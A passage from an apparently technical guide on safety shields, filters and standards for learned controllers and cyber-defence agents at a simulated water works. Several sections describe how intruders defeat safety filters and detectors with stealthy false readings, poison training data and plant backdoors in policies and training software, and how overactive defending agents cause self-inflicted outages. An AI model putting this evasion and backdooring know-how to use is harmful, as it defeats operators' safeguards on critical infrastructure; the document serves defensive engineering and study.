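| Simplex | A trusted controller and a proof of where it works | Plants that already have a good conventional controller |
| Shield computed in advance | A model with few enough states to list | Choices between a few actions |
| Barrier-function filter | A function for which a permitted action always exists | Settings that change continuously and quickly |
| Predictive filter | A model that runs faster than the process, and a safe place for plans to end | Slow processes and long delays |

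### A shield on a simulated power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator. Before each action, the shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the action if it would overload a power line. A loading of 1 means a line is at its thermal limit. Each episode lasts up to 200 steps but ends early if the grid collapses.

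| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | None |
| Normal operation | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Forced line outage | Policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | None |
| Forced line outage | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Forced line outage | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

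The shield clearly helped the ordinary policy, but the result still depended heavily on the policy. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as "a runtime invariant, independent of policy quality". After a line outage, the shielded ordinary policy's average peak loading was 1.14, which is over the limit, while the two-level policy stayed at 0.85 with the same kind of shield. Even in normal operation, an average of 187.6 steps means that some shielded episodes ended early.

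This can happen because, according to the paper's appendix, the shield replaces a rejected action with no action and does not check whether doing nothing is safe. (The main text instead describes a search for the nearest safe action.) After an outage, the remaining lines may already be overloaded, or heading for an overload that no single action can prevent. A one-step check cannot keep the grid out of this state, which corresponds to 3.8 metres with the valve open in the earlier example. The shield also simulates with the environment's own model and has complete observations, whereas a real operator has an approximate model and imperfect measurements.

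The two-level policy's perfect record is also hard to credit to the shield, which rejected only one action in every four episodes. Malik did not report how that policy performed in the outage test without the shield. On a larger grid, every version lasted all 200 steps, and the ordinary policy without a shield had nearly the same peak loading (0.88) as the full system (0.87). Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable model, and that handling slowly spreading overloads would require looking further ahead.

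Checking every action by simulation can also take too long on a large grid. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a neural network to predict each action's overload risk and gives the policy only a short list of candidates. This saves time, but the network's predictions can be wrong, so they cannot replace a shield.

### Stronger guarantees for grids and tanks

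Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, offer better evidence, although their test systems use conventional controllers. They place a barrier-function filter around the existing controller to keep frequency and voltage within limits, then calculate the reachable set of the grid, controller and filter together. Their models keep the equations for power flow through the network. Many earlier studies removed these equations, but a filter cannot directly limit the voltages without them.

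Delay matters here, as it does in the tank. A command to a generator passes through four or five stages before it affects the voltage, so the filter needs a version of the barrier condition that accounts for all of them. Albustami and colleagues report certified safety for disturbances within set bounds on two models, one with four generators and one with ten. The framework also accepts a learned policy, provided that the policy's output does not jump when its inputs change slightly.

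The certificate has conditions. Sometimes no command within the equipment's limits satisfies the barrier condition. The filter then accepts a shortfall, called slack, and keeps it as small as it can:

minimise ‖u − u(proposed)‖² + κ‖ξ‖²

Here ξ is the slack and κ is its weight. Safety is guaranteed only while ξ is zero, though the method still bounds how far the process can pass the limit when it isn't. Engineers should therefore record the slack during operation, because a filter that always returns an answer can seem to be always succeeding. The analysis also omits equipment limiters and switching, so it does not cover the grid's behavior at the moment a breaker opens.

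*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for process plants that is itself trained. Like a predictive filter, it solves an optimisation problem at each step, but it learns the problem's parameters instead of deriving them from a model. This structure still allows a formal certificate of lasting safety. In simulations with four connected tanks, the filter intervened less and computed faster than a conventional predictive filter. None of these studies tested a filter on a working plant.

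### When some risk is acceptable

A shield that forbids every action with any chance of harm may forbid nearly everything. Suppose the water works accepts a 5 per cent chance of an overflow during an unusual night's operation. A simple shield might permit any action that adds no more than 1 percentage point of risk. If the agent takes ten actions at that limit, the chance of an overflow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent.

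*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that common probabilistic shields have this flaw because they judge each action separately. A shield that added up the risk taken so far would stop the agent at the sixth action, but this isn't always enough either.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be low or high tonight. If it is low, the agent could take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of an overflow. If it is high, the agent could take a different gamble with a 10 per cent chance of draining the tank. An agent that gambles in only one of these cases has an overall risk of 5 per cent, which is acceptable. An agent that gambles in both has an overall risk of 10 per cent.

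The shield sees only the night that occurs. If it permits both gambles, it lets the third agent break the limit. If it blocks either one, it interferes with an agent that was safe. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no shield can always guarantee a probabilistic limit and also leave every safe policy alone. They describe three ways to choose between these aims:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible on the other kind of night. It permits both gambles, so it can exceed the limit.
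- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other night and blocks both gambles.
- A saturated shield permits as much as it can without exceeding the limit, for example the gamble on low-demand nights only. Someone has to choose which gamble to permit.

Their program builds a shield close to the third kind. It starts with a list that permits only the safest actions, then adds decisions from the agent's logs one at a time, recalculating the worst risk the list allows after each addition. If the risk exceeds the limit, the program removes the latest addition. The list can grow during operation, but only between episodes. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it during an episode can let unsafe policies through, even if every version of the list is safe.

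The table shows two of their tests. In one, an agent manages a device's power and must not let the battery run out. In the other, an agent flies a delivery drone.

| Shield | Battery: risk (limit 1%) | Battery: actions allowed | Drone: risk (limit 20%) | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids all avoidable risk | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Judges each action separately | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
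| Built from logs | 1.0% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

In both tests, the shield that judged each action separately never intervened. The shield built from logs stayed within the limit and allowed the drone three times as many actions as the strictest shield. But the shield built from logs needs a record of earlier actions, and its guarantee assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, including, for a defending agent, those that describe an intruder no one has observed.

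Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the safe set from recorded data instead. The process can stay inside their sets for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The size of N matters because a 99 per cent guarantee for one hour, renewed every hour, amounts to only 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent, over a day. The proof also requires independent data for each stage of the calculation. They caution that if engineers reuse the same data to search for the set and keep updating the shield, the guarantee no longer follows without a further argument.

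### A shield for the defending agent

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2021) used a constraint solver to test a learned defender's actions against safety and security rules. Ghanem puts the check, called a shield, between the agent's belief b and the plant. If the policy's action for that belief passes the check, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the system carries out a designated safe action such as "increase passive monitoring only". The shield's rules include bans on actively scanning fragile PLCs and on limiting write commands while operators are recovering the process.

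Ghanem wants the shield to be simpler and more cautious than the policy, and independent of it. The formula undermines this independence by giving the shield the same belief as the policy, so if the belief is wrong, both can be wrong. A shield for the water works should get the tank level and the state of each machine directly.

The shield's first rule could be that the agent must never take down both operator displays at once. Le and Stadler's agent can break this rule with a single action, "reset everything". Removing that action isn't enough, because if a display takes three minutes to restart, an agent that acts every 30 seconds can reset the second display before the first is back. The shield therefore has to track which resets are still running, just as the shield for the slow valve stores the last command.

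| Proposed action | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Reset one display | The other display works and shows a level less than 10 seconds old |
| Reset the workstation | Nobody is using it to load a program into a PLC |
| Restart a tank's PLC | The level is at least 2.5 metres, the reading is less than a minute old, a display works, and the other tank's PLC is running |
| Reset everything | Never permitted |

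These conditions apply in addition to any human approval, and they are simple enough to check completely. If each display and the workstation take six steps to restart and each PLC takes ten, there are 7³ × 11² = 41,503 combinations of running and partly restarted machines. A model checker can go through them all and confirm that the agent's resets never leave the operators without a display. The result depends on the restart times being right, and an intruder could still crash the second display while the first restarts.

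The shield must also report the executed action to the agent. If the shield replaces a reset with a wait but the agent's particle filter is updated as if the reset had happened, the resulting belief will show a clean machine while the intruder is still on it.

### When refusing is the wrong choice

Suppose an intruder has taken over the tank's PLC and is holding the inlet shut while demand is at its highest. The level is 2.4 metres, so the shield refuses a restart. The water falls below 1 metre in less than six minutes and keeps falling. With a restart, it would have dropped to 1.15 metres in five minutes, and the PLC would then have opened the inlet again, if the restart had removed the intruder. Even at 2.0 metres a restart would be better, because the level would dip to 0.75 metres and then recover, whereas waiting would empty the tank.

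The 2.5-metre rule compares a restart with a working PLC. Once an intruder controls the valve, doing nothing is no longer a safe fallback. Malik's shield has the same weakness when it replaces rejected actions with no action. A shield should use the same model to check both the proposed action and the fallback. If neither is safe, it should choose the less harmful one and call the operator.

Kang and colleagues allow for such cases with conditions that temporarily widen what the agent may do. In their example, the agent can isolate a production machine, which the rules otherwise forbid, if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has confirmed that the system's software is genuine. The water works could permit a restart below 2.5 metres if a separate flow meter shows that the inlet is already shut against the operators' orders. An intruder who can falsify the flow meter's reading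 could then trigger a restart at low water, so the exception, like the rule, needs a trustworthy reading.

The learned controller needs an equally careful choice of fallback:

- Holding the last inflow looks harmless, but the tank will eventually overflow or run low if demand stays below or above it.
- Shutting the valve prevents an overflow, but at the highest demand it takes the tank from 3.9 metres to below 1 within twelve minutes.
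- The one-neuron policy keeps the level safe indefinitely, as long as the level reading and the valve work.

If the fallback runs on the same PLC as the learned controller, a restart stops both. A second controller with its own level sensor and valve would keep working, and would let the defending agent safely restart the first PLC when the water level is low.

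## Protect the agent against false data and tampering

The proofs and shields described so far assume that the measurements are true, and most tests assume that the policy in service is the one the engineers trained. An intruder in the control network may be able to falsify the measurements and alter the policy.

Suppose the tank is at its limit of 4.0 metres and an intruder changes the reading to 3.5. The one-step shield calculates an upper limit of 8.3 − 2 × 3.5 = 1.3 for the inflow, so it permits a fully open valve. At low demand, the level reaches 4.35 metres a minute later.

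If engineers know that the reading is wrong by at most 0.2 metres, they can design the shield for the worst case. At a reading of 3.7 metres, the true level may be 3.9, so the shield limits the inflow to 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the error has no known bound, the true level could be anywhere from 1 to 4 metres. The inflow must be at most 0.3 at 4 metres and at least 0.5 at 1 metre, so no command is safe at both levels.

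| What the intruder changes | Possible effect at the water works | Countermeasures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor values | The shield lets the tank overflow | Independent sensors, physical checks, worst-case margins | Proofs, if the error or the number of false sensors has a known limit |
| Commands to the valve | The valve opens although the PLC ordered it shut | Authenticated commands, a separate valve-position sensor | Tests |
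| Network traffic and alerts | The defending agent misses an intruder or restarts a healthy PLC | Adversarial training, detection of unfamiliar situations, a limit on resets | Tests, except that engineers can prove what a reset limit prevents |
| Training data | The policy learns to control a different tank | Isolated training systems, comparison with known physics | A proof of the danger, but not of the defence |
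| The model file or its supplier | The policy contains a hidden trigger | Signed files, records of origin, a shield | A signature shows that the file is unchanged, not that it is harmless |

### False readings that raise no alarm

A physical consistency check compares each reading with what the process could have done. A fall from 4.0 to 3.5 metres in one minute fails the check, because the tank can lose at most 0.25 metres a minute. An intruder can pass the check by falsifying the level gradually. Suppose demand is 0.3 and the intruder reports levels as if demand were 0.5. Every reading is physically possible, but the gap between the true and reported levels grows by 0.1 metres a minute. The one-neuron policy holds the reported level near 2.25 metres, while the real tank, starting from 2.5 metres, overflows in the 18th minute.

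Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate how large this gap can become when an intruder controls every sensor but stays below the alarm threshold. In their example, the largest possible error is 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack. A safety filter designed for the smaller error let the simulated system become unsafe, while the same filter designed for the larger error kept it safe. However, such a wide margin can make a controller perform much worse. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) had already shown that false readings can switch off a filter of this type. It also proposed a detector for the resulting bias and demonstrated it on one simple system.

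Stafström and colleagues also prove that the error can grow without limit unless the process settles by itself. The sample tank doesn't, because its level keeps rising as long as inflow exceeds demand. They propose a local controller that stabilises the process without relying on the network. For the tank, this could be a mechanical float valve that gradually closes the inlet as the water rises.

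Lowering the alarm threshold also limits the error, but it causes more false alarms. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, Stafström and colleagues could often lower the threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms. Another option is to improve the check itself. If a separate flow meter measures the tank's demand to within 0.01, an undetected error can grow by only 0.01 metres a minute. The same attack then takes more than two hours, which gives the night operator time to check the tank.

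### Independent sensors and commands

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows the whole system and its defences but can falsify only a limited number of sensors. With enough redundancy, a program can work out the true state. If the attacker can falsify only one of the tank's level sensors, three are enough, because the other two will agree.

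If there are only two sensors and they read 3.5 and 4.0 metres, nobody can tell which is false. The safety filter must then choose a command that is safe at both levels, so the inflow can be at most 0.3. Listing every plausible state takes too long in a large plant, so Tan and colleagues calculate a cautious bound on the safe commands directly. This is faster but can restrict the controller more than necessary. Their proof covers linear systems with an accurate model, and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the approach to sensors with limited noise.

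The proof depends on how many sensors an intruder can falsify, which depends partly on the wiring. If three level sensors report through the same server, an intruder who controls that server can falsify all three. At least two of them need their own path to the shield.

The intruder may also alter the commands. If the PLC orders an inflow of 0.4, the intruder can open the valve fully and report the levels that an inflow of 0.4 would have produced. A consistency check that uses only these commands and readings will find nothing wrong. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) studies both such attacks and ways to detect them, because testing either depends on the other. It cites the November 2023 attack on the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, as an example of the wider threat to PLCs. Intruders compromised a PLC that regulated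 water pressure, and operators had to switch to manual control.

Authenticating commands, which the IEC 62443 security standards also address, makes it harder for an intruder to insert false ones between the PLC and the valve, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the PLC. A position sensor on the valve, wired separately to the shield, would reveal the mismatch in either case.

### Proofs that allow for wrong readings

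If the error has a known limit, engineers can include it in a closed-loop proof. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the error as an opponent who chooses the worst possible value at every moment. They start with a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the tank, it could be the distance to the nearer limit. They then calculate

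V(x) = the smallest value of l that the opponent can force, starting from state x

If V(x) is positive, a process that starts in state x stays safe for the whole period, as long as the errors stay within the limit. The program works backwards from the end of the period over a grid of states. It keeps the controller fixed, so it can handle a neural network once another tool has bounded the network's outputs.

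The worst case for the one-neuron policy can be worked out by hand. If the reading can be wrong by up to E metres, the highest level at which the tank can settle is 2.75 + E metres and the lowest is 2.25 − E metres. The policy therefore keeps the tank between 1 and 4 metres for any error up to 1.25 metres. A policy that runs the tank right up to the limit, as the ordinary one-step shield allows, can overflow it with an error of one centimetre. Keeping the level well away from the limits therefore gives some protection against false data, even without a special defence.

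Lin and colleagues tested their method on an aircraft that taxis along a runway and estimates its position from camera images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if its estimation errors fall within a range that covers 99.68 per cent of the errors in the test images. With a range that covers 99.7 per cent, the original controller was no longer safe, but they used the calculation to find other settings that were safe.

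In a second case, a rover had to avoid obstacles. Even 10,000 random simulations from each starting state missed many states from which it could collide. In a simpler test with a neural controller, the region that an established verification tool marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's. The new method's main disadvantage is that its grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the aircraft and the rover have only three each.

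In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) address sensors that sometimes misclassify the state, for example by reporting a high level as normal. They estimate a range for each error rate from labelled data, and their shield tracks the states that fit the readings so far. For a limited number of steps, every action the shield permits has at least a stated probability of staying safe. This guarantee holds with high probability if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges.

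Both methods base their error limits on ordinary mistakes, and an intruder can exceed those limits. A camera that misjudges one image in 300 by a wide margin may misjudge every image that badly once someone tampers with it. The proofs therefore hold during an attack only if something, such as redundant sensors, enforces the limit.

### Training on deceptive data

Adversarial training exposes a policy to false data while it learns. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tried this on a simulated distribution grid with 123 connection points. Their learned controller acts once an hour. The attacker knew the full policy and could alter each voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of its normal value. The table shows how often voltages strayed more than 5 per cent from normal over 50 simulated days.

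| Training | Violations, no attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against the weaker attack | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Against the stronger attack | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training worked very well here and slightly improved the controller's reward when there was no attack. But these results come from tests with errors no larger than those in training. The 257 violations show what can happen when the real attack is stronger than the one the designers used. Reward was also a poor guide to safety, because for the ordinary controller, the weaker attack lowered the average reward more than the stronger one did but caused far fewer violations.

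Defending agents face a similar problem because they rely on alerts from other software. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested five types of neural intrusion detector on a laboratory liquid-mixing system built with real industrial equipment. An attacking agent trained to avoid detection reduced the detectors' recall, the share of attacks they caught, by 17 to 28 per cent without inside knowledge. The reduction was 29 to 69 per cent with partial knowledge and reached 99.95 per cent with full knowledge. Pasikhani and colleagues propose training the detectors against such an attacker. They did not test detectors that check physical consistency, so their results do not show how well those would resist such an attacker.

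Small amounts of false traffic can also distort an investigation. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs the steps of an attack from computer records. When testers added false network records equal to 5 per cent of a machine's daily volume, the program's precision (the share of its findings that were correct) fell from 90.4 to 81.7 per cent.

### When the intruder provokes the defender

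An intruder who cannot reach the tank's PLC may still be able to make the defending agent restart it. The simple agent in the earlier failure-rate calculation resets a machine whenever it detects a burst of packets. Someone who can cause bursts at will can therefore keep that machine out of service without breaking into it.

An agent can cause this kind of harm even when nobody provokes it. The overactive agent on the Swedish cyber range caused it, but also limited the attacker's damage more than any other defender did. Nyberg and colleagues think both results probably occurred because the agent also reacted to events on neighbouring machines.

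*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls the result of such overreactions "self-inflicted denial-of-service". Its system must complete set evidence-gathering steps before it can take a disruptive action. A second, more cautious policy challenges the first, and the system refers doubtful cases to a person. On recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, it raised false alarms in 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other methods, and still caught 96 per cent of attacks. But recorded attackers don't react to the defence, so this test doesn't show how often a determined intruder could provoke an overreaction.

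Another safeguard detects situations the agent did not meet in training. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, recorded 10,000 CAGE-2 episodes for each of two attackers and counted how often each action led from one observed state to another. Their monitor flags any transition that never occurred in those records. When the attacker switched strategy, the monitor detected the switch at the next step.

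However, the share of ordinary episodes that the monitor flags is sensitive to its setting. It flagged 1.5 per cent of them with the exploring attacker and 0.1 per cent with the direct one. When it was set to flag changes with a recorded probability below 1 in 100,000 as well, these figures rose to 100 and 78 per cent. The monitor also cannot detect deception that looks like familiar traffic.

In the simulator, the agent responded to a flag by restoring the affected machine, which usually returned the network to familiar states. In a plant, this would give an intruder another way to trigger resets, since unusual traffic is easy to produce. A safer response is for the agent to stop acting alone and call an operator. Samaddar and colleagues also say the purpose of such monitoring is to hand unfamiliar situations to experts.

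A limit on restarts works even when the agent receives false data. Suppose an intruder keeps the level shown to the defending agent at 2.8 metres, so the shield's 2.5-metre rule permits every restart. The tank's own controller still receives true readings, and the actual level has settled at 2.25 metres at the highest demand. Two restarts in a row would lower the level by 2.5 metres and empty the tank. If the shield permits only one restart an hour, the level falls to 1 metre, the lowest safe level, and the one-neuron policy then has 55 minutes to refill the tank.

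Engineers can prove this result because the shield only has to count restarts and the calculation does not depend on the agent's beliefs. Under this limit, however, an intruder can provoke the one permitted restart and then begin the real attack, so an operator must be able to approve a second one.

### Training data and the model file

An intruder who reaches the training data can do damage before the agent enters service. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, prove this for controllers designed directly from recorded measurements. An attacker can alter the records so that any controller that would stabilise the system they describe makes the real one unstable. The attacker does not need to know the plant's equations or how the controller is designed. The theorem covers linear systems and simple feedback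 controllers, not reinforcement learning, but a policy trained in a simulator fitted to false records faces the same basic danger.

The false records can agree with each other, so checking them only against one another may reveal nothing. Digge and colleagues point out that the older practice of building a model first gives engineers a natural opportunity to find errors. At the water works, an engineer who knows the tank's floor area can calculate how fast an inflow should raise the level and check the records against the result. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) advises isolating the computers used for training so that attackers have great difficulty reaching them.

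A finished policy can also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it take an action chosen by the attacker. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, altered policies for six video games after training, without access to the training data. The altered policies took the attacker's chosen action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the trigger appeared, and kept 85 to 100 per cent of their normal performance when it did not. Two leading defences removed an older type of backdoor but failed against this one in all three games tested. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the altered policy still averaged about −20 with either defence. These results include no comparable test on an industrial controller, but the 299 clean episodes discussed earlier would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in them.

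Retraining the policy from scratch removes a backdoor in the policy file, but it doesn't help if the fault is in the training software. Vyas and colleagues also placed a backdoor in a standard software component, which then passes the backdoor on to every policy trained with that component. They recommend checking the integrity of the whole supply chain, recording where each model came from, and monitoring the agent's behaviour in service. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a defence that works on a policy already in use, without its training data or access to its internal workings. This could help a plant whose supplier will not disclose either.

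A digital signature protects the policy file between testing and use. The team that tested the policy signs the file, and the plant's computer won't load a file that doesn't match the signature. The signature check detects any later change, as long as the signing key stays secret and the intruder cannot disable the check. It doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the team signed it.

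A closed-loop proof can exclude some backdoors because it covers every input in its range, including any triggers. It applies only to the exact policy that the engineers verified, so they should sign only that file. A shield with trustworthy readings also stops a tampered learned controller from overfilling the tank. It gives less protection against a tampered defending agent, which could do nothing while an intruder takes over the PLC. The plant therefore needs a separate alarm that doesn't depend on the agent.

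## Find out which standards and laws apply

After separating the safety trip, proving the shield correct and signing the policy file, an engineer still has to convince an assessor or a regulator that these measures are enough. Assessors compare a plant with published standards, most of which predate learned agents. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes them compulsory. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for industrial plants. It describes its documents as recommendations and leaves certification to independent bodies.

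### The general safety standard and its process-industry version

IEC 61508 covers safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. It sets requirements for each stage from the first hazard analysis through design, testing and operation to decommissioning, with separate requirements for hardware and software. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that engineers follow it worldwide, but that it is not a harmonised standard under any EU product directive. Complying with it therefore doesn't create a legal presumption that a product meets EU law.

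IEC 61511 adapts the general standard, IEC 61508, for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition, with an amendment from 2017. The standard covers how plant owners should specify, install and test their safety systems. For software written in a general-purpose programming language, it refers to Part 3 of IEC 61508, which would normally apply to a neural network inside a safety function.

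IEC 61511 also bars an owner from claiming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour for the ordinary control system, unless the owner builds that system to the safety standard. This limit equals 0.088 failures a year, or one in about 11 years. The tank's risk budget allowed a learned controller 0.1 excursions a year. Even with a closed-loop proof, the owner could therefore claim only slightly better performance than the budget requires, and could not use the proof to justify a weaker trip.

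### Where the software methods fail

Before safety functions contained software, engineers worried mainly about random hardware failures. TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, explains that software shifted attention to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design (ISO/IEC, 2024). Nobody can usually calculate the probability of such a mistake. However, according to the introduction to the new draft of Part 3 (IEC, 2025), a developer may claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting all the standard's requirements. This claim depends on the development process, so it means little if the process can't find the faults in a trained network.

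Traceability is the first difficulty. An ordinary PLC program for the tank might have a line that fully opens the inlet when the level is below 1.5 metres. An engineer can trace that line to the requirement that the tank recover from low levels. In a network with thousands of weights, most weights affect the inflow at many levels, and no single weight implements the requirement.

Code review has a similar problem. The agent's behaviour comes from its weights, which a reviewer can't interpret by reading them. The reviewer can check the few lines of code that multiply inputs by weights and add them up, but even if those lines are correct, they don't show how the agent will behave.

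Test coverage measures how much of the program the tests have executed. The 2010 edition of Part 3 recommends executing every statement at SIL 1, and recommends it more strongly from SIL 2. Suppose the tank's one-neuron policy runs as

u = max(0, wh + b)

with w = −0.4 and b = 1.4. A test at 2 metres and another at 3.75 metres exercise both outcomes of the "max", so coverage is complete. Now suppose training had produced w = 0.4 and b = −0.6 instead. Tests at 1 and 3 metres again give complete coverage of the same code, but this policy opens the valve further as the tank fills. Starting from 3 metres with demand at 0.4, the tank overflows in the seventh minute.

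TR 5469 lists five verification problems: there is no specification in advance, engineers cannot separate one behaviour from the others, tests cover too little, and models can be unpredictable and can drift. ISO/IEC also warn that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. For SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of Part 3 advises against using AI to correct faults during operation.

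Some established methods still help. A closed-loop proof is a formal method, and for the one-neuron policy it connects a requirement directly to the numbers in the controller. Version control and repeat testing after a change work for retrained policies as well as edited code. These methods support an argument for a learned agent, but they aren't the complete set that the SIL claim depends on.

### Three technology classes and six usage levels

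TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety methods work on it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises them. Existing standards are enough to develop and review class I technology. They are only partly enough for class II, which needs further methods to show that it has the required properties. Existing techniques do not work for class III.

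The class depends on both the size of the network and how well engineers understand the process. ISO/IEC point out that compatibility with safety requirements is easier to demonstrate when a known scientific relationship connects inputs to outputs. The water level follows such a relationship, so an engineer could argue that the one-neuron policy belongs in class I and a larger controller with a closed-loop proof in class II. A defending agent depends on how intruders behave, and no comparable equation describes that. The best argument for putting it in class II would be based on a fixed list of permitted actions, measured failure rates and an independent shield. An agent that keeps learning in the plant without such limits would be hard to place in any class but III.

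Usage levels describe what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The water works examples are additions.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide what the function does | A network decides when the trip closes the second inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make that decision | A network looks for wear in the float switch |
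| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A learned program writes the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A learned program helps design a display of the trip's status |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller makes the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to prevent any effect | A forecast that no risk calculation relies on |

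The learned controller belongs at level C, even if it cannot interfere with the trip, because its mistakes determine how often the trip has to act.

A defending agent that only records traffic can be at level D. If it is allowed to restart the tank's PLC or reset the alarm display, it is at level C, because it can cause an excursion or keep the operator from stopping one. An agent that could change the trip's settings would directly affect the safety function and remove all the separation that levels C and D assume. The rule that the defending agent must never change the trip therefore also keeps its assessment manageable.

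A shield written in ordinary code contains no AI, so it has no class or usage level. But if the owner counts on it to reduce risk, it is a safety function, and its code, hardware and sensors have to meet IEC 61508. A trained shield, such as Yin and colleagues' filter, would be at usage level A1 in that role. An owner who doesn't count on the shield avoids this work but must show that the trip and the other layers reduce risk enough without it.

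Flehmig and colleagues describe an example of level D. Their system estimates the size of a hydrogen leak while a ship is refueling and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. A separate conventional controller performs the shutdown. They argue that a fault in the AI could trigger unnecessary action but could not compromise the shutdown. This is reasonable as long as nobody counts the operator's response to the forecast as a layer of protection. The tank's calculation did count the operator, who stopped nine excursions in ten. If a misleading forecast reduced that to five in ten, the overflow rate would be five times as high and level D would no longer apply.

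Their summary of TR 5469 also lists three ways to design a system around an AI component. The system can have a non-AI backup, as in the Simplex architecture, a supervisor that limits the AI's actions, as a shield does, or several AI models that vote. Voting is the weakest choice for the tank if all the models learned in the same simulator, because an error in the simulator can make them agree on the wrong inflow. Flehmig and colleagues add a guard that checks incoming data and a monitor that tells the operator when the AI meets unfamiliar conditions.

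### The third edition of IEC 61508

The new edition will bring the technology classes into the general standard. In the draft of Part 1, which BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* reproduces, the standard applies to class I algorithms and, in combination with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II algorithms. Class III is not included, and the draft mentions it only in a note that safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs such an algorithm. A computer can therefore have a SIL rating while the class III policy running on it has none, so a supplier's certificate for the hardware is no evidence about the agent.

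The draft of Part 3, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, does not match this. Its scope lists classes II and III together under "does apply", without any condition about TS 22440. This may be a drafting error, since the draft's foreword limits all AI requirements to references to outside guidance. A supplier who quotes only Part 3 could make the standard appear to cover far more than Part 1 does.

IEC had not published the new edition as of the latest listings. The vote on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma, a site that tracks standards, still lists *IEC 61508-1 ED3* as "in development". The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The abstract of the final Part 1 shows that the scope still contains a clarification about AI classes, but it does not reproduce the clause. An owner should therefore read the published text before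 relying on the draft's treatment of class II or class III.

Other changes affect learned agents without mentioning them. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements for offline support tools and for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The draft's definition of safety-related software includes software used to develop a safety system. For a network in a safety function, the training program, the simulator and the verifier would all need scrutiny as tools. Vyas and colleagues showed the need for this scrutiny by planting a backdoor in a standard software component.

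The draft of Part 3 also has an annex on preventing programs on the same computer from interfering with each other's memory or timing. If a shield shares a PLC with a learned policy, the policy must not be able to overwrite the shield's data or use so much processing time that the shield's check comes late. Running the shield on a separate computer is often easier to justify to an assessor.

### How far TS 22440 has come

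ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440 in three parts. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is doing the work. Each part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system containing AI, and AI used as a design tool.

| Part | Content | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered in May 2024; a German adoption project began in February 2025 |
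| 2 | Guidance | Registered in May 2024 |
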